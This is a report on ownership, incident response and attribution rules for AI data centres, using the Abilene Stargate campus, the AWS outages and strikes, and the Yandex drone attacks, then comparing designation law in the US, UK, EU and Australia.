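# Rules on ownership, incident response and attribution for critical AI computing infrastructure

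## AI data centres, who controls each part, and the three kinds of rule

AI compute infrastructure consists of the data centres, specialised chips, power, cooling and network links used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the cloud software that shares this equipment among customers. Private companies own most of it. States have long had special rules for other privately owned systems that a country cannot do without, such as power grids, telephone networks and submarine cables. Those rules cover who may own such a system, who takes charge when it fails, and how investigators identify who attacked it. The question of whether AI data centres need the same treatment became more pressing in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Oliver Jabbour argues that they do need it in *When data centres become targets*,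 an article for the World Economic Forum.

### What is in the building

An AI data centre does its computing on chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or similar devices that do many simple calculations at once. The chips sit in servers, the servers in racks about the size of a tall cupboard, and the racks in rows in a data hall. High-speed links connect the chips so that thousands can work on one problem.

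Most of the rest of the building exists to bring in electricity and take out heat. A rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, according to figures from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The upper figure is roughly the average draw of two hundred American homes. Any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot take such racks without rebuilding, so an ordinary server hall is a poor substitute for an AI hall that has burned down. Building controls, which are small industrial computers that do no AI work, run the pumps, chillers, circuit breakers and door locks. These controls matter because chips shut themselves down when they overheat, so a hall cannot run for long without its pumps.

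The chips do two different jobs. Training builds a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal numbers, called weights. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need to be close together, and one bad link can stall the whole run. Developers save copies of the weights as they go and restart from the last copy after a failure. Serving a model to users, called inference, requires less coordination between chips. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, and a company can keep copies of the model at several sites and steer requests away from a broken one, provided it has spare chips elsewhere. Jabbour cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that inference will take more than half of all AI computing by 2030. A lost site would then be easier to route around in principle, but many more people would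 notice the loss at once.

Cloud companies arrange their sites in regions and availability zones. A region is a cluster of sites in one area. A zone is one or more data centres within the region, with its own power and cooling, so that a fire or a blown transformer in one zone should leave the others running. The control plane is the software that starts, stops, moves and configures computing work in these zones. If it fails, customers whose servers are still running in a healthy zone may be unable to start new ones. Large training campuses do not closely follow this pattern because they are designed to put as many chips as possible in one place.

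### Who holds what at one site

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is a good example because more of its paperwork is public than usual. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme involving the model developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

Lancium, an energy and land developer, owns the site and its electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a directory of data centres. Lancium is a portfolio company of the investment firm Blackstone, and the chipmaker Nvidia also bought a stake in August 2026, according to *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026), an announcement by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm on the deal. The announcement gave no price. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $3 billion in Stargate data center developer* (2026), relaying a report by the Information, put the price at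 $2 billion for roughly a fifth of the company, with another $1 billion to follow if Lancium meets targets such as grid connections.

Another company, the utility AEP Texas, links the campus to the state grid through two substations. A gas plant on the site also supports the eight Stargate buildings, but accounts of its role differ. Lockwood describes a 360.5-megawatt backup plant with no connection to the grid. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres from satellite images and filings, reported in April that the campus was running on a mix of gas and grid power. This matters because a plant that already supplies part of the daily load cannot also serve as a full backup.

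Crusoe, a data centre builder, leases the land from Lancium and put up the buildings. In 2024 the plan was for Crusoe to "own and develop" the data centre. By May 2025 the money came from a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, funds managed by Blue Owl, and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Crusoe (2025). JPMorgan arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). A lender normally has no control over how the pumps are run, but it may gain that control if the borrower defaults.

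Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe, owns the chips inside them and runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. OpenAI owns none of the real estate, as Baxtel's *OpenAI* notes. It is the tenant, meaning the customer whose programs and data run on someone else's equipment. It is also the model developer, and its models' weights are probably the most valuable thing on the premises. Its customers' data passes through the same machines. Next door, Crusoe is building two more data centres for Microsoft, also on Lancium's land, so rival cloud companies now share a landlord.

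That makes six roles: holder of the land and building, power supplier, chip owner, cloud operator, tenant and model developer. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and operates the cloud, while OpenAI is both the tenant and the model developer. The land and building there belong to different parties, although they sound like one role. All six roles could be held by separate companies. For example, a finance company can own chips that a cloud firm operates, and a bank can rent them to run a model that somebody else developed.

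Other sites divide the roles differently. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares their use with Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so a single failure there would affect several competing AI developers. At PORTS-Pike, a campus planned in Ohio, SoftBank's SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), Nvidia's lawyers on the deal. Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment, and OpenAI will be the customer. Nvidia is also providing credit support for the land, power and building shell and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (NVIDIA, 2026). That investment gives Nvidia influence that the building's deed or share register would not show.

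### Size, cost and concentration

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (November 2026) estimates that the computers at Abilene can draw 824 megawatts. Cooling, lighting and other uses bring the campus total to about 1.2 gigawatts, and published figures for data centres often confuse the two measures. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch infers from satellite images and the pace of earlier work that the last two have also been delivered. Together, the eight buildings have the computing power of about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. By Epoch's count, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Abilene's computing power equals about a twentieth of that total. Stargate's seven American sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, which is comparable to New York City's peak demand.

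The buildings cost less than the chips inside them. Jabbour cites a range of $9.3 million to $15 million per megawatt for building an American data centre, from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. For Abilene, TechSpot reported in 2025 that Crusoe and Blue Owl had raised $15 billion for construction, while Oracle had committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips. Epoch puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, well below the sum of those two figures, so any total has a wide margin of error. But if the reported split is even roughly right, a government that examines only the sale of land and buildings misses most of the spending.

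Cloud computing as a whole is concentrated too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which draws on data from Synergy Research Group. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* that the market reached $168 billion in the third quarter and that Amazon's cloud arm had revenue of $46 billion. Google gained three points of market share over the year and Amazon lost three. Haranas (2026) also noted in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic is a model developer and a tenant at Colossus 2, so a company can rent computing from one firm and sell it to others. These shares measure revenue, so they are weak evidence of who controls the largest clusters of AI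 chips.

### Critical infrastructure and the rules that come with it

Critical infrastructure means assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public safety. Each country defines these assets in its own law or policy and draws up its own list by officially designating individual assets, companies or whole sectors.

Jabbour's case for including AI data centres rests largely on their electricity use. American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of national demand. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect that share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Electricity use is weaker support than it appears, because a country could lose a facility that uses a lot of power without much harm if nobody depended on its output. Jabbour's other argument, which fits the definition better,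 is that as companies and public bodies build inference into payments, logistics, hospitals and government services, a computing outage begins to spread from sector to sector as a power cut does. How far that has already happened will differ a good deal between countries, and between a campus that trains models and one that serves them.

Three kinds of rule usually apply to infrastructure of this sort, and each answers a different question.

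- **Ownership rules** settle who may own or control the asset, and with what duties. Investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign purchases and can block them or attach conditions, is the best-known example. At Abilene, officials would first have to decide which layer they meant, and whether Nvidia's stake in Lancium or a lender's rights over the buildings amounted to control.
- **Incident response rules** settle who must act when the asset fails, and who may give orders. Some include a step-in power, which lets a government direct or take over part of a private operator's response in an emergency. If the cooling failed at Abilene, Oracle would see its chips shutting down, but the fault might lie in Crusoe's building or Lancium's substation, and OpenAI would be the one with users to warn.
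- **Attribution rules** settle how investigators establish the cause and the culprit, and what follows: a repair, a prosecution, sanctions, a claim for compensation or a military reply.

The word "attribution" covers three separate findings: what caused an incident, who carried it out, and whether a state is legally responsible. Suppose the cooling pumps in one building stop and the chips shut down. Engineers discover that somebody used a maintenance contractor's password to change the pump settings. Analysts then match the intruder's tools and servers to a known hacking group. A foreign state's legal responsibility may depend on whether its officers directed the group. A repair crew needs only the cause, but a government that wants reparation from another state needs all three findings, so an attacker who expects this has good reason to work through intermediaries. Cyber attacks on cooling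 and power controls also help attackers avoid attribution because, according to Help Net Security, they leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does.

### The case for and against new rules

Many engineers and companies would say that none of this needs new law, because nobody has a stronger motive to keep a data centre running than the firms that paid for it. A cloud provider with frequent outages loses customers, and its contracts commonly require it to refund part of their fees. Its engineers know the equipment far better than a ministry does and can change a design in weeks. Tenants who want more safety can rent from two providers or in two regions. There is some evidence that companies spread their risks without being required to. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and moved the capacity to other locations, and the Stargate sites draw on several sources of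 power. This evidence is modest because Epoch explains the on-site gas plants as a way around long queues for a grid connection and does not mention resilience.

Public rules can also hinder the response to an incident. After the March strikes, a UAE insurance platform wanted to move its work temporarily out of the region, but it first needed a regulator's approval because local law required insurance data to stay in the country. Jabbour argues that governments should improve such rules by adding a provision for "emergency data mobility" before an emergency occurs.

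The opposing view is that a firm that spends on protection in proportion to its own losses will spend too little to protect everyone else. In Uptime Institute survey data that Jabbour cites, most operators put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000, and about one in five incidents cost more than $1 million. A company running a site worth billions can afford such losses, but they may not include what a hospital or a payment network loses when the service it relies on stops. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, extends the argument to defence, since the American military now runs important work on commercial clouds, where acceptable downtime is set by contract. Rough, a cloud systems engineer, wants binding requirements for redundancy across several clouds, agreed thresholds for responding to attacks, and procedures for nationalising critical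 resources in an emergency.

Rough is more persuasive on the gap than on the remedy. In one of the essay's own examples, North Korean hackers breached South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, even though the defence ministry ran the centre directly. The better argument for public rules is probably that governments have powers companies lack. Oracle can add pumps and generators, but it cannot compel a foreign-owned supplier to hand over its records, close the airspace over a campus, or impose sanctions on the government behind an attack.

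## What redundancy protects against and where it stops

Engineers usually protect against the loss of a data centre through redundancy, which means spare or duplicate capacity that takes over when a component fails. Cloud companies pay for it at every level, from standby generators to whole extra zones. If redundancy works well enough, states have much less reason to write new rules. How well it works depends mainly on whether the original and the spare can fail together.

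### The arithmetic of three zones

If each of three zones is down for a fraction *u* of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is *u*³. When *u* is 0.001, each zone is down for a little under nine hours a year, but all three are down together for an average of only 0.03 seconds a year. A customer whose service can run in any one of the zones would never notice that downtime.

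Real zones share software, staff, suppliers and weather. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent components at once, and a simple way to allow for it is to let *b* stand for the share of each zone's downtime that comes from such events. The fraction of time with all three zones down is then about

*b* × *u* + ((1 − *b*) × *u*)³

The left-hand term covers shared events, and the cubed term covers three separate failures that coincide. If *b* is 0.05, so that 95 percent of each zone's downtime is still independent of the other zones, the total rises to about 0.00005, or 26 minutes a year. This is fifty thousand times the earlier figure.

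Nearly all of the 26 minutes comes from the shared events, and extra zones don't reduce that downtime. Two zones would already bring the figure down to about 27 minutes. The third saves roughly half a minute a year, and a fourth would save a few hundredths of a second. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single zone by a factor of at most about 1/*b*, here twenty. Beyond that, the money is better spent on making the zones less alike, for example with different software, separate power grids or more distance between them. Both values here are only illustrative, and real values of *b* are hard to estimate because large shared failures are rare.

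Even this version fails against an attacker who chooses targets, because *b* is an average over past accidents, and accidents such as fires aren't aimed at particular zones. Someone who wants a region offline and knows it has three zones will aim at all three. If each drone has an even chance of disabling a zone, one drone per zone would disable all three only one time in eight, but five per zone would do it about nine times in ten. The chance of losing all three zones therefore depends on how many drones the attacker uses.

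The damage also lasts longer. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a campaign that takes the whole region offline for six months, the expected downtime is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That is a hundred times the common-cause figure, and it does not depend on *u* or *b*. Engineers cannot measure the 1 percent from maintenance records, because it depends on politics and can change within a week.

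### A software fault in Virginia, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a large common-cause failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025, with no attacker involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up DynamoDB's address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. An AWS program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. Each copy ran "fully independently" in a different zone, so that losing a zone would not stop the updates.

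Just before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start of its work that its list was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed the newest list there. The late Enactor overwrote that list with its older one, which the other Enactor then deleted while clearing away old lists. This left DynamoDB's address in the region blank and the system in a state that prevented any of the three Enactors from filling it in, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Redundancy was part of the cause in this case, because a single Enactor could not have collided with another.

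DynamoDB was unreachable for just under three hours. With the illustrative numbers above, three independent zones would take more than 300,000 years to build up that much joint downtime.

The knock-on effects lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon. Existing servers kept running, but for hours customers could not reliably start new ones, because the control plane needed DynamoDB to renew a record for every physical machine every few minutes. When the database came back, so many renewals were outstanding that they expired faster than the software could complete them, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Later in the morning, a health-checking system began wrongly marking new servers as unhealthy because their network settings had not yet arrived. This triggered automatic switching between zones, which took working capacity out of service, and engineers turned the switching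 off at 9:36.

Using multiple regions helped more than using multiple zones. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they lagged behind the originals in Virginia. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, the company's data warehouse, could not log in with one common type of credential worldwide, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. The public noticed the outage mostly through other companies' products, such as the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

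### Drones in the Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). At one UAE site, 404 Media reported, the fire department switched off both the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire, so backup power could not keep the site running.

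The strikes impaired two of AWS's three zones in the UAE. The third kept operating, but some of its services suffered because they relied on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Customers had generally planned for the loss of one zone at a time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how losing two at once defeated those plans and caused simultaneous outages in computing, storage and databases. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, lists three large Emirati banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem among those that reported outages. Some affected companies had no real business in the region and had not known that their work ran there.

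A second zone in Bahrain went down in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that, by AWS's account, the damage in Bahrain was beyond what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had at first kept running, and promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027.

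According to the AWS statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, most customers had nonetheless resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. This is good evidence for long-distance redundancy, though AWS did not give a number or describe the remaining customers. Customers could restore only from backups that already existed, and AWS leaves it to them to keep remote copies. By 2 March, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) was advising users of its software to recover from their copies in another region, "ideally in Europe". Customers legally required to keep data in the country may have had no such copy, and Abuwasel points out that backups kept only in the same targeted region can be lost along with the originals.

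### Yandex, October 2026

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine and also offers cloud computing, payments, taxis, maps and food delivery. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centres in Russia within four days. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the Sasovo strike to the night of 7 October, the Kaluga strike to 9 October and the Vladimir strike to the night before it was reported on 12 October. Other accounts date the Vladimir strike to 11 October. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the Abilene campus's capacity.

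The three sites attacked were more important than a typical site among the six. Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Sasovo and Vladimir together housed all three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. A random choice of three sites from the six would produce this set one time in twenty. Range and air defences may also have limited Ukraine's choice of targets, but an operator planning spare capacity should expect to lose its best sites first.

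The effects reached beyond Yandex's own customers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported trouble with Pulkovo airport's online services and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food.

By 11 October Yandex was gradually restoring search, maps, taxis and email, so the surviving sites were carrying some of the load. The cloud business recovered more slowly and was still in emergency mode on 12 October, with limits on new capacity and faults in some databases, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). An industry source told The Insider that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months, and other companies in the market thought it nearly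 impossible to buy servers in volume before the end of the year. Yandex advised cloud customers to consider other recovery plans rather than rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud. It also arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to take in affected customers faster.

Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that they run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Within days of the Vladimir strike, Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

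### The case for relying on redundancy

Submarine cables are the best evidence that spare capacity can protect privately owned infrastructure without much help from the state. Most of a cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Nobody can hide the cables, because charts have to show where they lie so that fishing crews can avoid them. Just under 600 cables carry more than 95 percent of the data sent between continents.

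The undersea cable network has about 200 faults a year. The vast majority are accidents, and fishing and anchoring cause about 70 percent of all faults. Usually hardly anyone notices, because operators link each point on the network to at least two others and reroute traffic when a cable breaks. About two dozen repair ships are on call around the clock, and the fleet has 62 vessels counting ships that install cable. Botting (2025) and Stronge (2025), both in *Securing Global Communications*, gave these figures at a joint hearing of two House Homeland Security subcommittees in November 2025. Botting works on security policy at the law firm Venable, and Stronge heads research at TeleGeography, a company that maps and measures telecoms networks.

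"Redundancy is resilience," Botting told the subcommittees. If cables are plentiful and repairs are quick, a cut achieves little, so an adversary has less reason to make one. An attacker would gain little, for example, by cutting one of the 96 cables that land in the United States. Redundancy therefore deters attacks as well as limiting their damage, which partly answers the objection that attackers choose their targets.

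Stronge argues that cable owners have already spent billions on new routes, deeper burial and repair ships because downtime is so expensive, and that the defences they built against anchors also work against saboteurs. The repair record supports this argument: the number of repairs fell slightly over the past decade, even though the length of cable in service grew by more than half. Repairs now take an average of a month and a half to begin, yet Americans rarely lose service.

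Public rules can also weaken redundancy. Botting reported that American permits for a new cable once took less than a year but now take more than three and can involve up to eleven agencies. Such delays discourage new routes and can leave cables bunched at the same landing site, according to Help Net Security's *Keeping the internet afloat*, a summary of a longer report by Botting. A government that took three years to license backup data centres would create the same problem. The UAE insurance platform faced a similar one in March, when it needed a regulator's approval to move its work.

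But neither witness thought redundancy was enough by itself. Botting also stressed that governments almost never investigate whether a cable break was negligent or deliberate. Stronge asked Congress to raise the penalties for damaging a cable, which date from an 1884 treaty and are capped at $5,000 for deliberate damage.

### Where the cable record is weaker

Redundancy can easily handle the 200 faults a year because they are scattered in time and place. But where cables run close together, one event can cut several. In 2008 a tanker off Sicily accidentally dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres and damaged six telecoms cables. Stronge also cites a British report that a ship sailing from Land's End towards Aberystwyth would cross about twenty cables. Small places have less redundancy because they have few routes. Two cuts in 2023 knocked Taiwan's Matsu Islands offline, and the 14,000 residents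 had limited service for weeks.

Experts disagree about how much the repair fleet is to blame for slow cable repairs. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the delays partly to a stretched industry and to ships that are mostly more than twenty or thirty years old. Stronge attributes most of the delay to permits and other paperwork, since sailing to the fault is only a small part of the wait. Stronge has the better evidence for ordinary years, because industry figures break the delay down by stage. But ordinary years don't test the fleet's limits. Fifty deliberate cuts in one week would give the fleet three months' normal work at once, and Stronge testified that repairs in some regions already queue when faults coincide.

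Losing a data centre is also harder to recover from than losing a cable. A cable stores almost no data, so a cut delays messages without destroying records. A cut cable can be spliced, while a burned-out data hall needs chips, transformers and cooling equipment that may take months to arrive. The numbers are smaller too, with three AWS zones in the UAE compared with 96 cables landing in the United States. Cable accidents also happen every week, which keeps repair ships and crews in steady work. Data centres burn down or get bombed too rarely for any company to make a living by keeping crews and equipment on standby to rebuild them.

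### Why AI makes spares scarcer

An AI service can move to another site only if chips are free there. If an operator has *n* equal sites and wants to keep serving every customer after losing *k* of them, it can load each site to at most 1 − *k*/*n* of its capacity. With three sites and one loss, the limit is two thirds. With two losses out of three, as happened in the UAE, the limit is one third, so the operator would need three times the chips that its customers use. With three losses out of six, as Yandex had in whole or part, the limit is one half.

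Few companies are likely to pay for that. A full duplicate of Abilene's chips would cost roughly another $40 billion and become outdated while it sat idle. Demand also exceeds supply. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas after the September announcement that people do not realise how scarce computing for AI is. A manager who keeps a third of the chips idle while customers are queuing for them loses revenue every day to insure against an event that may never happen.

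A company that both trains and serves models has cheaper reserves. In an emergency, it can pause training and use those chips to answer users' requests, if the chips are suitable and the site has the necessary network connections. It can also offer a smaller model or slower answers until capacity returns. These measures could probably cover the loss of one site in a large fleet, but they are less effective if the lost site provides a large share of total capacity, as a campus the size of Abilene may.

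A large training run is much harder to move than a service that answers users' questions. If developers copy the weights to another city every hour, a strike destroys at most an hour of progress. But resuming the run requires another cluster of similar size that also has the training data. A run that used 100,000 chips would take at least four times as long on 25,000 of the same kind, and engineers would first have to change how the model is divided among the chips. Spare capacity in several half-empty data centers in different countries could be enough to serve users well but would be almost useless for continuing the run.

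Losing a training campus mainly delays a developer's next model, while losing a serving site immediately interrupts services people are using. Serving therefore needs backup more than training does, and it is also easier to back up. A government worried about sudden harm to the public has some reason to start with serving sites.

### Jobs that a spare cannot do

Keeping more copies increases some risks. If a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing a model's weights from a given site, keeping them at three equally protected sites raises the chance of a theft to about 3 percent. Automatic copying also spreads tampering. If an intruder alters a file in one zone, the cloud may copy the change to the others, leaving no intact version unless the operator has kept older ones out of the intruder's reach.

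Redundant copies usually have the same owner, too. Spreading them across three zones does not protect a customer if the company that runs the zones goes bankrupt, obeys a foreign government's order to cut the customer off, or comes under hostile control. A second provider helps, as long as it does not rent its chips or buildings from the first.

When spare capacity runs short, someone has to decide who gets what is left. In October 2025, AWS slowed background jobs on one of its services so that requests needing an immediate answer could go through. That rule was technically sensible, but it did not take into account whether a request came from a hospital or a game. A single shortage at Yandex affected both glucose monitors and food delivery. A company in that position has no obvious authority to rank its customers by their importance to the public, and little of the information it would need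 to do so.

Redundancy can also make people less curious about what caused a failure. Once traffic has moved to another cable, the owner's customers are content and an inquiry is an extra expense, which may partly explain why so few cable breaks get a proper investigation. Investigators and courts still have to find out who was responsible, decide whether an attack was lawful and work out who pays for it.

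Spares also leave the attacker able to strike again. Yandex still had most of its network after Sasovo and was hit again the next day, and again two days later. Plentiful spares may persuade an adversary that an attack is pointless, as Botting argues, but an adversary who can reach the spares lacks that reason to stop. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the same congressional hearing that if foreign commandos sabotaged infrastructure on American soil, the US government would go after the people responsible as well as repair the damage.

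## How a data centre becomes critical infrastructure in law

A government that wants certain data centres to prepare for attacks, or to serve hospitals first in a shortage, identifies them by designating them as critical infrastructure. Countries differ on who decides, what test applies, which duties follow and what help the operator gets in return.

Suppose a developer builds an AI site that draws 100 megawatts in total, about a twelfth as much as Abilene. The developer runs the power and cooling and leases the halls to a cloud company, which installs the chips and sells computing to an AI model developer, a bank and a government department.

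### United States

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition dates from 2001 and contains no size threshold. The president decides which industries meet it. National Security Memorandum 22, issued in April 2024, lists 16 sectors. Each has a lead agency that is supposed to identify risks and help companies deal with them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead agency for nine of the sectors.

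Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* sets out a four-part test that CISA has proposed for adding a critical infrastructure sector. The sector must be a collection of assets with a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings. The test only guides the president, so an industry that passes it is not entitled to designation.

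Data centres have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. They fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, according to House testimony on 29 April by Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. CISA leads both sectors, so the split matters less than it might.

Companies in a listed sector get more benefits than obligations. The benefits include free incident response, security software and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. In May 2026 CISA announced CI Fortify, guidance that tells operators to prepare for a conflict in which phone and internet links fail and intruders may already be inside their control systems. The guidance is not legally binding, but a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify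 Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), warns that regulators, insurers and courts may hold operators to it after an incident.

Both companies at the 100-megawatt site would belong to listed sectors without having to apply or pass a test. CISA could offer them advice, which they could decline. The cloud company would have to meet the security standards of FedRAMP, a federal programme for cloud suppliers, but only for the systems it sells to the government department. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that no federal rule requires background checks on people with access to an AI data centre.

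### United Kingdom

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 by ministerial announcement, without legislation. Operators gained priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and a dedicated team of officials to work with in an emergency, but took on no new legal duties.

The duties come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. It extends regulations from 2018 that already covered cloud services but not the data centres that house them. As introduced, the bill applies to data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for itself. IT load is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

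Operators above the threshold must register, take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems, and report serious incidents. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises them jointly with the technology department. Fines can reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the duties also need secondary legislation, so not all of them will take effect when the bill passes.

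If cooling and other uses take 30 of the example site's 100 megawatts, its IT load is 70 megawatts, or seventy times the threshold. The developer would be responsible for the security and resilience of the data centre, including its power and cooling. The cloud company would be accountable to a different regulator, the data protection authority, for its own service. A single pump failure could therefore involve both companies and both regulators.

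### European Union

The EU has two relevant directives, both from 2022, which member states must implement through national laws. The NIS2 Directive covers cyber security and names data centre and cloud providers among the businesses it regulates. Whether it applies depends on the size of the company rather than the site. It covers medium-sized and larger companies, which generally means those with at least 50 staff or with turnover and assets above €10 million. Large companies count as "essential", so regulators can inspect and audit them at any time. For medium-sized companies, regulators act mainly when they have evidence that a company has broken the rules.

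Companies covered by NIS2 must plan for incidents, keep backups, check the security of their suppliers and protect the physical surroundings of their systems. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. A separate regulation from October 2024 adds detailed requirements for cloud and data centre providers, including how they protect their power and cooling. National law must set the maximum fine for essential companies at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own law, and many missed the deadline.

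The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify individual critical companies, based on how many users each one has, which other sectors depend on it and what alternatives exist. These criteria are a better guide than company size to who would suffer from an outage. The directive includes digital infrastructure companies but exempts them from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers them. A data centre operator that a government identifies as critical becomes "essential" under NIS2, whatever its size, but does not have to write the resilience plan that a critical power company must. Member states can impose stricter rules.

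The developer in the example would almost certainly count as a large company even with few staff, because a 100-megawatt site is worth roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion, excluding chips, at the American building costs cited by Jabbour. Both the developer and the cloud company would probably be essential, but they might not share a regulator. NIS2 generally places data centre and cloud providers under the country where they make their main cyber security decisions. If the cloud company made those decisions in Ireland, the Irish authority would supervise the company even if the site were in Spain.

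### Australia

In 2021, Australia's Parliament extended the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 to 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. Whether a data centre is critical under the act depends on its customers, and there is no threshold in megawatts or staff. A data centre is critical if a provider uses it wholly or primarily to sell storage or processing to a government body. It is also critical if the customer operates another critical asset, such as a bank or a power network, and the service handles that customer's business-critical data. Both tests are met only if the provider knows it is serving such a customer, so the act requires operators of critical assets to identify themselves to their data providers.

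The operator must then give the government details of who owns and controls the asset, report cyber incidents, and keep a written programme for managing risks. The programme must cover cyber attacks, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards, and the board must approve a report on it each year. The home affairs minister can impose further duties, such as exercises and vulnerability assessments, on assets of national significance. The act also lets the government intervene in a serious incident.

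The example site has a bank and a government department among its customers, so the cloud company would have to check whether the site qualifies. It clearly would if those two customers took most of the capacity. If the AI developer took 95 percent, lawyers could argue over how "wholly or primarily" applies. The customer test reflects public dependence more closely than a test based on megawatts, but a site can move in or out of the category when a tenant signs or leaves.

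The systems differ more when an AI developer owns the whole site and uses it only to train its own models. The British bill still applies, because 70 megawatts is well above its 10-megawatt threshold for in-house data centres. NIS2 probably does not, because it excludes data centres that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes. The Australian customer test would not cover the site either, although the minister can declare an individual asset critical. Excluding a training site is reasonable if the concern is a sudden outage, since losing the site mainly delays the next model. It makes less sense if the concern is theft, because the model weights stored there could be worth more to a foreign state than anything at a site that serves banks.

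### The American proposals of 2026

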